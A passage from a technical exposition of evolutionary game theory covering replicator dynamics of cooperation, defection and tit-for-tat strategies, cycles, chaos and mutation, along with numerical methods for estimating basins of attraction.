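The right edge is no longer a line of rest points, because ALLC now displaces TFT along its whole length. ALLD displaces ALLC along the bottom edge. On the left edge, TFT must now start above 11.2% of the population to displace ALLD, up from 5.9%. Rare newcomers can invade a population made up entirely of ALLC or TFT, but not one made up entirely of ALLD.

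The cost also creates a rest point inside the triangle. TFT and ALLC earn the same when TFT's advantage against defectors equals its cost, so 0.9x_D = 0.09 and x_D = 0.1. ALLD and ALLC earn the same when 2x_C + x_D = 1.6x_T. The shares must sum to 1, which gives

(x_C, x_D, x_T) ≈ (0.372, 0.100, 0.528).

Subtracting the eigenvalue for changes in the total from the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal entries gives the sum of the two eigenvalues that determine stability. This sum equals the average payoff players get against their own strategy minus the average they get overall. The first average is 0.372 × 3 + 0.100 × 1 + 0.528 × 2.91 ≈ 2.7525 and the second is 2.7. The difference is 0.0525, so at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part and the rest point is unstable. Nearby populations spiral away from it. Each turn takes about 25 units of time and roughly doubles the distance.

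A replicator equation with three strategies has no limit cycle for the spiral to settle on, and ALLD is the only stable rest point. Almost every mixed population therefore ends in defection. The exceptions are the interior rest point and a single path that leads to the unstable mix on the left edge. A smaller cost moves the interior rest point towards the point on the right edge where x_C = 0.44, but the interior rest point is unstable at any positive cost. Above a cost of about 0.55 there is no interior rest point, and ALLD still takes over.

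A flat cost thus changes the prediction from cooperation in 84% of starting mixes to cooperation in almost none, but defectors may take a very long time to take over. In a population of TFT players with 1% ALLC and a few defectors, at a cost of 0.09, ALLC needs about 48 units of time to reach 43%, the point at which defectors start to gain. By then the defectors' share has shrunk by a factor of about 10²². In the equation, their share still recovers, and by the time it has, ALLC makes up about 97% of the population, so ALLD takes over. In any real population, the last defector would have disappeared long before, and only new arrivals or mutants could start the takeover. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) found in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* that, with such newcomers, a small population can even spend nearly all its time at TFT.

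The cost puts TFT at a disadvantage because TFT players never use their ability to retaliate against each other, and a mutant without that ability avoids the cost. Van Veelen and Garcia (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, prove a general version of this result for strategies that a machine with finitely many internal states can play. If each state has a cost, however small, no strategy that opens with cooperation is neutrally stable, and ALLD is the only ESS. In their simulations with low costs, populations still moved between strategies with different levels of cooperation, because a mutant with a tiny disadvantage is almost neutral and can spread by chance.

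### Leaving out the discounting

In the infinitely repeated game of Toupo and colleagues, TFT also earns the same payoff as ALLD against defectors, and this second tie eliminates ALLD's basin of attraction. The formula for the paths becomes v = Ku − 2 − 2u log u, which eventually falls to zero for every K. Every population that starts with all three strategies therefore ends in cooperation, even if only one player in a million uses TFT.

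That also changes when TFT has a cost. Toupo and colleagues draw the triangle for three sizes of cost, and ALLD takes over the population in all three cases.

| Where mixed populations end | TFT is free | TFT has a small cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds on average | 84% in cooperation, 16% in defection | Almost all in defection |
| Endless game, no discounting | All in cooperation | Almost all in defection |

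The tie between TFT and ALLC is the more important of the two. Without a cost, a little discounting changes the outcome only near the ALLD corner, and at δ = 0.999, over 99.8% of starting mixes still end in cooperation. Discounting therefore matters much more for how cooperation began among defectors than for whether it lasts. The tie between TFT and ALLC matters for both questions, because breaking it in ALLC's favor can destroy established cooperation.

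### Mistakes instead of a cost

Mistakes also break the tie between TFT and ALLC, but they don't have to lead to defection. Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, analysed the three strategies in an endlessly repeated game with rare errors. If helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3, their formula gives a rest point where each strategy makes up about a third of the population. Populations that start near this point circle it without converging on it or moving away.

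Baek and colleagues explain the circling by a symmetry. Exchanging the shares of ALLC and ALLD along any path and running it backwards gives another valid path. The central rest point therefore cannot attract populations, because it would also have to repel them.

This symmetry is specific to their model. In the running example, with ten rounds on average and one error per hundred moves, the payoff method for memory-one strategies gives a rest point with 41% ALLC, 3% ALLD and 56% TFT. The two eigenvalues sum to −0.004 and have a positive product, so the rest point is stable. Nearby populations spiral slowly towards it, and defectors remain a small minority.

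Errors hurt TFT among other TFT players, where feuds leave it earning 0.060 less per round than ALLC, but help it among ALLC players, where it earns 0.018 more. When an ALLC player defects by accident, TFT retaliates once, earns 5 instead of 3, and suffers no retaliation. This advantage keeps TFT from disappearing when ALLC is common. A fixed deduction from TFT's payoff never has that effect. If errors are combined with a deduction of 0.02 per round, the deduction outweighs the advantage, the sum of the eigenvalues becomes positive, and almost every mixed population ends in defection again.

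### Recognising a fragile tie

Toupo and colleagues call the line of rest points "structurally unstable", meaning that arbitrarily small changes to the equations can replace it with something different in kind. If two strategies both have zero payoffs against each other after the diagonal entries of the payoff matrix have been subtracted, every point on the edge between them is a rest point. If only one of the two payoffs is zero, such as TFT's against ALLD in the endless game, the edge is not a line of rest points, but the stability of one of its corners depends on a tie.

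Lines of rest points can also run through the interior. This happens when the conditions for equal payoffs reduce to the same equation, which holds along a line of mixes instead of at a single point. In *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, a line of unstable rest points separates populations that end with punishers from those that end with defectors.

A line of rest points makes a prediction unreliable if a third strategy can invade part of it. We can test for this with the method that gave 0.44, by calculating the third strategy's payoff lead at each point on the line and checking whether it changes sign. TFT and Grim, which cooperates until someone defects, also tie along a whole edge when nobody errs. But a defector earns only 1.4 against either of them, so it can't invade anywhere on that edge. Slightly lowering TFT's payoff would favor Grim, and the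 population would keep cooperating.

If the lead does change sign, the next step is to break the tie between TFT and ALLC deliberately, in each direction. In the running example, a bonus of 0.01 for TFT makes it a strict Nash equilibrium, and most mixed populations end up all TFT. A penalty of 0.01 sends almost all of them to ALLD. Because the outcome depends on the sign of such a small number, the modeller needs evidence about that number. No change in T, R, P, S or δ can break this tie, so the evidence must be about something that affects TFT and ALLC differently, such as the effort of watching a partner or the occasional mistake.

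## When strategy shares keep cycling

Some populations never settle at a rest point. When playing TFT slightly lowers a player's payoff, ALLC displaces TFT, ALLD then exploits ALLC, and TFT can displace ALLD if it is common enough. The resulting swings may die away, persist or grow. These patterns can look alike for the first few cycles, but a different test identifies each one.

| Pattern | What the shares do | Test |
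|---|---|---|
| Inward spiral | The swings shrink towards a rest point | The eigenvalues there are complex, with negative real parts |
| Closed orbits | Each swing repeats exactly, and its size depends on the starting mix | Some function of the shares stays constant along every path |
| Outward spiral to the corners | Each strategy in turn almost takes over | Each stay near a corner lasts longer than the one before, by a constant factor on average |
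| Limit cycle | The swings approach one particular size | Nearby paths from inside and outside the loop both approach it |
| Chaos | The swings never repeat exactly | Two almost identical populations drift apart exponentially |

### Rock–paper–scissors

The first three patterns all occur in rock–paper–scissors, where paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. Hofbauer and Sigmund mention bacteria that poison their neighbours and lizards that sneak matings as players of such games. After subtracting the diagonal entries, the symmetric version of the game has this matrix, with a and b positive:

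| Early growth rate of a few | among rock | among paper | among scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −a | b |
| Paper | b | 0 | −a |
| Scissors | −a | b | 0 |

The only rest point with all three strategies is the equal mix. The determinant of the matrix is b³ − a³, and Zeeman proved that its sign determines where the population goes. If the three wins and three losses differ in size, the determinant is the product of the wins minus the product of the losses, and the same rule holds.

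| Win b, loss a | Determinant | One turn near the rest point | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 7 | Takes 7.3 units of time and cuts the distance to 30% | Equal shares |
| 1, 1 | 0 | Takes 10.9 units and leaves the distance unchanged | Closed orbits |
| 1, 2 | −7 | Takes 7.3 units and multiplies the distance by 3.4 | Ever closer to the corners |

The figures for one turn come from the eigenvalues at the rest point, (a − b)/6 ± i√3(a + b)/6. These describe only small disturbances, but the product x₁x₂x₃ extends the result to the whole triangle. Its logarithm changes at the rate

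(b − a)[1 − 3(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁)],

and the square bracket is positive everywhere except at the equal mix, where it is zero. The product is largest at the equal mix and zero on the boundary. It therefore rises along every path if wins outweigh losses and falls if losses outweigh wins. If they are equal, it stays constant, and each path follows a closed curve on which the product keeps its starting value.

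In the third case, the population stays near each corner longer each time. While almost everyone plays rock, paper grows at rate 1 and scissors decline at rate 2. After 10 units of time, the share of scissors has fallen by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Once paper has taken over, scissors grow at rate 1 and need about 20 units to recover. Each stay is therefore about twice as long as the last, and in general a/b times as long. The population approaches a loop of corners and edges called a heteroclinic cycle. A real population would lose one of the strategies after a few turns, because its share would fall below that of a single individual.

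### When averages settle down

In the first two cases, the time averages of the shares converge to the rest point, even if the shares never do. As long as no share comes close to zero, the logarithm of each share stays bounded, so the share's average growth rate tends to zero. That growth rate is (Ax)_i − xᵀAx, so all strategies have the same average payoff over time. Because payoffs are linear in the shares, the average shares solve the same equations as the rest point. Long-run averages alone therefore cannot distinguish a population on a closed orbit from one at rest.

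In the third case, the averages keep moving. With a = 2 and b = 1, at the end of a stay the current strategy has taken up 4/7 of all the time so far, the previous one 2/7, and the third 1/7. These fractions rotate among the strategies from one stay to the next, so the averages travel around a triangle.

Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the same triangle is a limit cycle under the best-response dynamics, in which a few players at a time switch to the strategy that currently earns the most. They also report that for any rule that always moves the population towards better replies and changes smoothly with the payoffs, there are games in which many populations never reach the equilibrium.

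### Three strategies, no limit cycle

Zeeman classified the phase portraits of three-strategy games without special ties between payoffs. There are 33, or 19 if reversing all the arrows doesn't count as a difference. Immanuel Bomze later added the games with ties. None of these portraits contains a limit cycle. Closed orbits occur only in continuous families, as in the second rock–paper–scissors game.

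One proof uses the ratios u = x₁/x₃ and v = x₂/x₃. Once time is rescaled, the growth rate of each ratio is linear in u and v, as in the Lotka–Volterra equations that ecologists use for two interacting species. If there is an isolated rest point with all three strategies, one can weight areas in the (u, v) plane by a power of u times a power of v, chosen so that every region's weighted area grows at the same rate k. No path crosses a closed orbit, so the weighted area inside it stays constant and k must be 0. Every other region then keeps its weighted area too, so nearby paths can't spiral towards the orbit, because that would shrink the region between them and the orbit.

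With four strategies, both limit cycles and chaos can occur, and Hofbauer and Sigmund consider a complete classification out of reach. In continuous time, chaos takes at least four strategies, although *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices*, a survey by Duong and Han (2024), suggests that it is possible with three or more. Three shares that sum to 1 describe a point in a flat triangle, where paths can't cross, and this rules out chaos. Adding mutation makes limit cycles possible with three strategies, but not chaos.

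### Adding mutation

The replicator–mutator equation lets some offspring, or some imitators, end up with a different strategy from the one they inherited or copied. If f_j is the expected gain of strategy j, f̄ is the population average, and q_ji is the chance that a copy of j turns into i, the equation is

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j f_j q_ji − x_i f̄.

Without mutation, q_ii = 1 and the equation reduces to the replicator equation. Adding a positive constant to every payoff affects the dynamics only when there is mutation, because it raises the rate at which strategies are copied and so the rate at which mutants appear. In a simpler version of the equation, individuals switch strategy at a fixed rate μ whatever their payoff. Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, relate the first version to mutation in offspring and the simpler one to mutation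 in adults.

In rock–paper–scissors with wins of 1 and losses of 1 + ε, if every strategy mutates into each of the others at rate μ, mutation pulls every share towards one third. It lowers the real part of the eigenvalues at the equal mix from ε/6 to ε/6 − 3μ, so the mix is stable if μ is above ε/18. Below that value, the population settles into a stable limit cycle. For losses of 2, the critical rate is 1/18, or about 5.6%. As μ approaches zero, the cycle expands towards the corners. Mutation still stops the swings from getting longer each time, because it limits how rare a strategy can become.

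### Cycles of cooperation and defection

ALLC, ALLD and costly TFT would form a rock–paper–scissors cycle, except that a few TFT players can't invade a population of defectors. Without mutation, almost every mixed population therefore ends in defection. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak found a stable limit cycle when all three strategies mutate into one another, and Toupo and colleagues later asked how much mutation the cycle requires.

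They used the endless game without discounting, in which the gains are

f_D = 5x_C + x_D + x_T

f_T = 3x_C + x_D + 3x_T − c

f_C = 3x_C + 3x_T.

In their first case, the only mutation is from TFT to ALLC, with probability μ:

dx_D/dt = x_D(f_D − f̄)

dx_T/dt = x_T(f_T − f̄) − μx_T f_T

dx_C/dt = x_C(f_C − f̄) + μx_T f_T.

All-ALLD remains stable at every μ and c above zero. What else the population can do depends on both numbers. At a fixed low mutation rate, raising the cost takes it through four regimes:

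| Cost of TFT | Alternative to all-ALLD |
|---|---|
| Lowest | A stable mix of all three strategies, which nearby populations approach in a spiral |
| Low | A stable limit cycle |
| Higher | None, although an unstable mix still exists |
| Highest | None, and the mix has disappeared |

The cycle begins where the mix becomes unstable, at a cost of roughly 18μ² for small μ. The equations give a cost of 0.0018 for μ = 0.01 and 0.053 for μ = 0.05. Just above this cost, a small stable cycle surrounds the mix, and it widens as the cost rises. This transition is called a supercritical Hopf bifurcation.

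Toupo and colleagues numerically located the higher cost at which the cycle ends. A second rest point, a saddle, lies close to the ALLD–TFT edge and acts as TFT's invasion threshold. For the cycle to continue, enough TFT players must survive the peak in defectors to start the next recovery. As the cost rises, the cycle widens until it touches the saddle, which is called a homoclinic bifurcation. Beyond that cost, too few TFT players survive and ALLD takes over. The mix itself disappears at a cost of about 0.54 for μ = 0.01 and 0.33 for μ = 0.05.

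A mutation that only turns TFT players into ALLC players, whom defectors can exploit, helps cooperation because the defectors recover while more TFT players remain. In the earlier example with a cost but no mutation, ALLC had almost replaced TFT by the time the defectors recovered. If a steady trickle of mutants drives the change instead, starting from 99% TFT, the defectors are back to their original number before ALLC reaches 80%. They then meet fewer ALLC players and more TFT players than in the earlier example, and cooperation recovers.

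In the second case, defectors sometimes mutate into ALLC players. Toupo and colleagues show one population approaching its cycle at μ = 0.08 and c = 0.04. In their equations, the unstable mix is 51% ALLC, 8% ALLD and 41% TFT. Each turn around this mix, when the population is close to it, takes about 36 units of time and increases the population's distance from it by roughly a quarter. On the cycle, ALLD is almost absent except for brief spikes. Other starting mixes lead to a population of about 90% ALLD and 10% ALLC, which is as close to pure defection as the mutation allows.

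Toupo and colleagues found stable cycles for all six one-way mutations, always running from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back. If all the strategies mutate into one another, the defecting outcome disappears for a range of μ and c, and every population ends up on the cycle because ALLD players keep producing TFT players. In every case they examined, cycles exist at arbitrarily small values of μ and c. They conjecture that this holds for any pattern of mutation, but they checked only a handful of others and have no proof. Toupo and Strogatz proved the corresponding result for rock–paper–scissors, but only for mutation patterns under which an equal mix of the three strategies is an equilibrium.

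These cycles are easier to sustain without discounting. In the endless game, TFT's invasion threshold against ALLD falls to zero as TFT's cost does. At δ = 0.9, TFT needs nearly 6% of the population even with no cost. A swing that left TFT at 3% would therefore be survivable in the endless game if its cost were small, but could end cooperation in the running example.

Frequent mutation can also support cooperation when many more strategies are present. Simulations in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) produced high levels of cooperation even when the benefit of helping barely exceeded its cost. When mutation is rare, WSLS can sustain cooperation only if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

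### Chaos with four or more strategies

In *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nowak and Sigmund found both periodic attractors and heteroclinic cycles among strategies that respond only to the last move. In 1993 they reported chaos among ten strategies in a model where the whole population changes once per generation. These discrete updates can produce chaos by themselves. *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolutionary Dynamics in Discrete Time* (2011) shows that even two-strategy games become chaotic when the parameters are large enough, because the population overshoots its rest point by a different amount each time. In continuous time, a two-strategy population can only move steadily towards a rest point.

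A stricter test is whether chaos occurs in continuous time with as few strategies as possible. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (You, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) found that it does with ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS. A player who helps loses c and gives the partner 1, so T = 1, R = 1 − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The game repeats forever, each move goes wrong with probability 0.01, and the mutation rate is 0.0001, split equally among the other three strategies. For each value of c, the study followed the population from about 20,000 starting mixes.

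| Cost c | Where populations end |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Nearly all ALLD or nearly all WSLS, depending on the start |
| 0.46 | Either of these, or a stable limit cycle |
| 0.475 | Outcomes include two different cycles, one with two alternating peaks of WSLS and one with gradually growing peaks followed by a quiet spell |
| 0.453 | Outcomes include chaos |

WSLS resists invasion up to a cost c of about 0.49, or equivalently when the benefit is at least about twice the cost. The cycles appear from a cost of about 0.4 upwards. Averaged over time, TFT's share on these cycles is close to c and ALLD's is close to (1 − c)/2. Most of the rest is ALLC, and WSLS is rare. As c falls from 0.475 to 0.453, the cycle with two alternating peaks takes two turns to repeat, then four, then eight, until it never repeats. This is called period doubling and is a well-known route to chaos. The other cycle stays regular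 over this range, so one population may be predictable while another with the same cost is not.

To confirm the chaos, You and colleagues computed Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which differences between two nearly identical populations grow or shrink. A positive exponent means that small differences grow exponentially. In continuous time, a path that keeps moving must have one exponent equal to zero, and a numerical error could make it look slightly positive. You and colleagues therefore counted a path as chaotic only if the sum of its two largest exponents was positive. If the largest exponent is actually zero and the next is negative, a numerical error is unlikely to make their sum positive.

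Even the chaotic populations are partly predictable. The height of a peak in WSLS indicates how close the population will come to all-ALLD before it turns towards TFT, so an observer could forecast the next wave of defection but not waves much further ahead.

The costs at which this happens depend on the mutation rate μ, roughly in proportion to μ^0.1. This dependence is weak, but it means that no mutation rate is low enough to ignore. If the pattern continues to lower rates, cutting mutation a thousandfold would halve those costs, and the range of costs that produce chaos would disappear only as mutation vanished. The result also doesn't carry over directly to the running example, because T + S always equals R + P in You and colleagues' game, whatever the value of c. In the running example, T + S is 5 and R + P is 4.

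### Games of known length

Backward induction rules out cooperation in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and evolution without mutation leads to the same result. *Evolutionary stability in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Cressman 1996) proved that every population that starts as a mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium where everyone defects in every round. Which equilibrium it reaches depends on the starting mix. In the simulations in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar 1989), populations could seem to have settled with some cooperation, which lasted for long periods before it died out. Nachbar attributed the success of cooperation in Axelrod's best-known simulation to its restricted list of strategies, which left no equilibrium of pure defection.

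Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, added mutation at a constant rate, equally likely to produce any strategy. In one of their examples, the game lasts ten rounds, with payoffs T = 1.33, R = 1, P = 0.2 and S = 0. They began with eleven strategies, each of which cooperates for a set number of rounds, or until the partner defects, and then defects for good. ALLD is the one that cooperates for zero rounds.

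When a population starts out fully cooperative, players who defect only in the last round take over first, then those who defect in the last two, and so on until ALLD dominates. At high mutation rates, mutants can become numerous enough to restore cooperation for a while. At a rate of about 0.0002, cooperation never returned. Lindgren and Verendel proved that a population dominated by ALLD is stable whenever the mutation rate is low enough, so mutation alone doesn't overturn Cressman's result.

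They then added two kinds of strategy. A Convincer cooperates in the first two rounds whatever the partner does. A Follower defects in the first round but cooperates in the second if the partner cooperated in the first. Each then plays like the original strategies up to its own cutoff round. Defection from the first round is still the only equilibrium outcome, but when T and P are low, the population now keeps returning to cooperation, however low the mutation rate.

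Followers make the difference because selection doesn't remove them from a population of defectors. They defect in every round there and earn the same as everyone else, so mutation slowly increases their number. A Convincer who meets ALLD earns 1.6 over the ten rounds, 0.4 less than ALLD would. But a Convincer who cooperates until round nine earns 9.33 from a Follower who is willing to cooperate until round ten, while ALLD would earn 2 from the same Follower. Convincers can therefore spread once about 5% of the population are Followers of that kind. If the Followers are willing to cooperate only in round two, the required share is 40%.

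Without mutation, a population of 97% ALLD and 3% Followers would stay as it is, which is why Cressman's equilibria depend on the starting mix. The two strategies earn equal payoffs along a line of such equilibria, and mutation moves the population along it until Convincers can invade, much as drift moves TFT populations towards too much ALLC. The original eleven strategies include no such tie, since every other strategy does strictly worse than ALLD in a population of defectors.

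Longer games allow these cycles over a wider range of payoffs. In part of that range, a stable defecting population exists alongside the cycle, so the outcome depends on the initial strategy shares. As the mutation rate falls, Followers take longer to accumulate, and the cooperative part of the cycle takes up a smaller fraction of the time. At very low rates, the population defects almost all the time, as Cressman's theorem predicts.

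## Computing trajectories and basins of attraction

For the three-strategy running example, an exact formula gives the paths and shows that 128/153 (83.7%) of starting mixes lie in the basin of cooperation. Such formulas are rare with four or more strategies, so modellers compute many paths from random starts and count how many end at each outcome. Running the program on the three-strategy game first can expose bugs, because its result can be checked against the exact answer.

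### A working procedure

*Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) sets out the basic method. One draws N starting states at random, follows each until its outcome is clear, counts the M that reach a given outcome, and estimates the size of that outcome's basin as M/N. The version below adds an eigenvalue check and replaces the shares x_i with u_i = ln(x_i/x_n) to prevent rounding errors.

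```
repeat N times:
    for each strategy i: y_i = -ln(random number between 0 and 1)
    u_i = ln(y_i / y_n)
    while t < time limit:
        advance u by one adaptive Runge-Kutta step of
            du_i/dt = (Ax)_i - (Ax)_n
        x_i = exp(u_i) / sum of all exp(u_j)
        if x is in a capture region: record its outcome, end run
        if x is very close to a rest point z:
            if all eigenvalues at z are negative (real parts):
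                record z, end run
    if nothing recorded: record "unresolved"
for each outcome: S = M/N, error = sqrt(S(1 - S)/N)
```

A capture region is a set of states from which every path provably leads to the same outcome. In the running example, one such region contains all populations where ALLD players outnumber TFT players by more than 16 to 1. ALLD earns more than both other strategies there, so the ratio keeps rising and ALLD takes over. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) derives capture regions from the payoffs for games between two populations.

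Zero eigenvalues need separate treatment. In the running example, cooperative trajectories end at many different points on the TFT–ALLC edge, where one eigenvalue is always zero. The program should count all such endpoints with an ALLC share below 0.44 as one outcome, "no defectors left", because defectors can't return there.

With 2,000 starts, the sampling error for the cooperative basin is √(0.837 × 0.163/2,000), or 0.8 percentage points. The formula doesn't depend on the number of strategies, but halving the error takes four times as many starts. The formula also fails for very small basins, because it gives an error of zero when no run reaches an outcome, even though 2,000 starts have about one chance in seven of missing a basin that covers 0.1% of all states. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) uses the Agresti–Coull correction, which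 at the usual 95% level amounts to adding two runs that reach the outcome and two that don't. If none of the 2,000 runs reaches the outcome, the estimated basin size is then 0.10%, with an error of 0.07 percentage points.

Schultz and colleagues suggest repeating the whole estimate at lower numerical precision. If the result changes by less than the sampling error, rounding doesn't matter. They tried this on a driven pendulum whose basins have fractal borders. At lower precision, some starting points led to a different outcome, but most of the estimated basin sizes changed by less than the sampling error.

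A proof can sometimes rule out cycles, which simulations from a sample of starting points cannot do because every start might miss them. In *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*, Ramazi and Cao (2019) studied ALLC, ALLD, TFT and a version of TFT that opens with defection, in a game where cooperating with a defector gives a higher payoff than mutual defection. They divided the state space into four regions, within each of which two ratios of strategy shares each move in only one direction, and proved that every population converges to a rest point.

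### Steps that overshoot

The simplest way to compute a path is Euler's method, which moves the population in a straight line for a short time h and then recalculates its direction. *Replicator Dynamics* applies it to Hawks and Doves with h = 0.1. The method works well there because the population approaches the even mix without circling it. But on a closed orbit, each straight step ends slightly outside the curve.

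In standard rock–paper–scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, small orbits circle the equal mix at ω = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 radians per unit of time. An Euler step of size h multiplies the distance from the centre by √(1 + h²ω²), which is 1.0017 for h = 0.1. One turn takes 109 steps at that size, so the orbit grows by about 20% per turn.

| Method | Step | Change in a small orbit per turn |
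|---|---|---|
| Euler | 0.5 | +145% |
| Euler | 0.1 | +20% |
| Euler | 0.01 | +1.8% |
| Pezzella's second-order method | 0.5 | +2% |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 0.5 | −0.01% |

Pezzella (2025), in *A Structure-Preserving Rational Integrator for the Replicator Dynamics on the Probability Simplex*, designed a second-order method that keeps the shares positive and summing to 1 for any step size h. A method can meet both conditions and still overshoot. For example, multiplying each share by exp(h(Ax)_i) and then rescaling keeps the shares valid, but small orbits grow at the same rate as with Euler's method.

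Halving the time step helps detect the error. An outward spiral caused by the error then grows about half as fast, while a real one, such as the one costly TFT produces, grows at the same rate. In standard rock–paper–scissors, another check is whether the product of the three shares stays constant, as it should.

Overshoot can reverse a conclusion about stability. In the running example with one error per hundred moves, the mix of 41% ALLC, 3% ALLD and 56% TFT is stable, but the population returns to it very slowly. Euler steps longer than about 0.2 make the mix appear unstable, even though a step of 0.2 allows more than 200 steps per turn around it. The remedy is to use an adaptive Runge–Kutta solver, which shortens its steps when the estimated error is too large, and to repeat the run with a tighter tolerance.

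For species that reproduce once per generation, the overshoot is real. Taylor and Jonker model this case by changing each share by

Δx_i = x_i[(Ax)_i − xᵀAx]/(1 + xᵀAx),

which is an Euler step of length 1/(1 + xᵀAx). Their example has payoff rows (−ε, 1, −1), (−1, −ε, 1) and (1, −1, −ε). For small positive ε, the equal mix is an ESS. With ε = 0.1, a small disturbance shrinks to 70% of its size each turn in continuous time but more than quadruples each turn when generations are separate. If every individual also had more than about four additional offspring regardless of the game, the shares would change less per generation and the ESS would be stable.

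Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three discrete-time models that all approach the replicator equation as the time step shrinks. They used a game with two choices, each of which becomes less attractive as more people make it. The generational model always converged. Proportional imitation, in which every update is exactly an Euler step, could converge, become unstable or turn chaotic at large steps, depending on the equilibrium. A learning rule with exponential weights almost always became chaotic once the step was large enough. The generational model is not guaranteed to converge with three strategies, because Taylor and Jonker's unstable example uses the same update rule.

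### Shares that vanish

Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. If a program calculates one strategy's share by subtracting the others from 1, a share far below 10⁻¹⁶ becomes zero, and the strategy can never return. When TFT's payoff is reduced by 0.09 per round, the share of defectors can shrink by a factor of 10²² before they recover and take over, so a program that calculates their share by subtraction would wrongly show lasting cooperation. *Effect of Parity in Cyclically Competing Communities* (2026) describes the same problem in an ecological model, where computed paths stay at an unstable rest point.

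Numerical errors can also make shares negative. In a tennis example in *Replicator Dynamics*, the last three values printed for one strategy go from −1.07 × 10⁻¹³ to −1.41 × 10⁻¹³, although its true share is positive and shrinking towards zero. Pezzella found much larger errors in a five-strategy game with rapid oscillations. With two standard solvers, some shares became negative or vanished and their total eventually collapsed, even at a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰. Resetting negative shares to zero hides evidence of the error and permanently removes the strategy.

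Logarithms solve both problems. A share that is 10⁻²⁴ of the last strategy's becomes u ≈ −55, and the shares calculated from u are always positive and sum to 1. *Complex behaviour in cyclic competition bimatrix games* (2016) uses these variables because they are more numerically stable. The list must exclude strategies with a share of exactly zero, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. As a check, *A mechanism for switching near a heteroclinic network* (2009) runs the same model with both ordinary and logarithmic variables. The computed paths eventually separate, but their qualitative behaviour is the same.

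Numerical errors can also create a false limit cycle. In rock–paper–scissors with wins of 1 and losses of 2, each stay near a corner should last about twice as long as the one before. But if a program never lets a share fall below 10⁻¹⁶, a strategy growing at rate 1 recovers in about 37 units of time, and the stays stop getting longer. Lowering the floor to 10⁻³² doubles their length. *Mind-to-mind heteroclinic coordination* (2018) notes that this false period is proportional to the logarithm of the size of the imperfection. The period of a true limit cycle barely changes as the numerical error shrinks.

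### Runs that stop too soon

Many programs end a run once the shares are hardly changing. Suppose a program stops when every share is changing by less than 0.001 per unit of time, TFT's payoff is reduced by 0.09, and the population starts with 99% TFT, nearly 1% ALLC and very few defectors. ALLC's share initially grows by 0.0009 per unit of time, so the program stops almost immediately and reports cooperation. If the run had continued for about 90 units of time, it would have shown defectors taking over.

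The eigenvalue check prevents the program from stopping a run too early. ALLC has an eigenvalue of +0.09 at the all-TFT corner, so the population will eventually leave and the run must continue. If the time runs out first, the program should report the run as unresolved. Leaving such runs out would bias the estimates towards outcomes that populations reach quickly. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* therefore gives the unresolved fraction separately.

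*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026) followed trajectories from 45,451 starting points on an even grid and classified all but one. The exception started exactly at an unstable rest point, so it stayed there. Such a grid works well for three strategies, but with many more it needs too many points to be practical.

### Starting points drawn unevenly

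Picking a random number between 0 and 1 for each strategy and dividing by the total doesn't sample the triangle evenly, as harningle (2025) warns in *uniform distribution after normalisation*. This method produces populations near the corners too rarely. Mixes with more than 90% of one strategy cover 3% of the triangle but come up only 0.6% of the time.

In the running example, that raises the estimated basin of cooperation from 83.7% to 90.6%, because most of the defecting basin lies close to the bottom edge. Using more starts reduces the random error but not this bias. The average share of each strategy is still one third, so checking the averages doesn't reveal the problem. A better test is to count the starts with more than 90% TFT, which should make up 1% of the sample.

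The pseudocode avoids the error by taking −ln of each random number before dividing by the total. This gives the flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes equal areas of the triangle equally likely.

### Following rest points as a payoff changes

Simulating the population forward in time finds only attracting states. Unstable rest points matter too, because the paths leading into them often form the borders between basins. Newton's method can find these points by solving the rest-point equations from a nearby guess. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) used this method to locate the unstable point between two basins, the larger of which covered about 80% of the starting states.

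One can trace how a rest point depends on a parameter by solving for it once, then repeatedly changing the parameter slightly, using the last solution as the next guess, and recording the eigenvalues. If a real eigenvalue reaches zero, the rest point is usually meeting another one. If the real part of a complex pair changes sign, nearby trajectories switch between spiraling inward and spiraling outward, and a limit cycle may appear.

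One way to test the program is to raise the cost of TFT in the running example from 0.09. The interior rest point should meet the unstable mix of ALLD and TFT when the cost reaches 0.554, where ALLD makes up 62% of the population. At higher costs, the equations still have a solution, but ALLC's share is negative, so the program must discard it.

This method fails where two rest points merge and disappear, because there is no nearby solution left to find. Continuation programs such as AUTO can follow the curve of solutions as it turns back at that point. *A trio of heteroclinic bifurcations arising from a model of spatially-extended Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2019) uses AUTO to trace where cycles end. The computation also needs a change of coordinates because some values come very close to zero.

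A population that starts far from a new stable rest point may not reach it. In the collective-risk game, changing a parameter creates a stable mix in which about half the population defects. Both eigenvalues at this mix are negative (−0.84 and −0.48), yet populations that start with mostly defectors still end in full defection.

### A game in which partners start again

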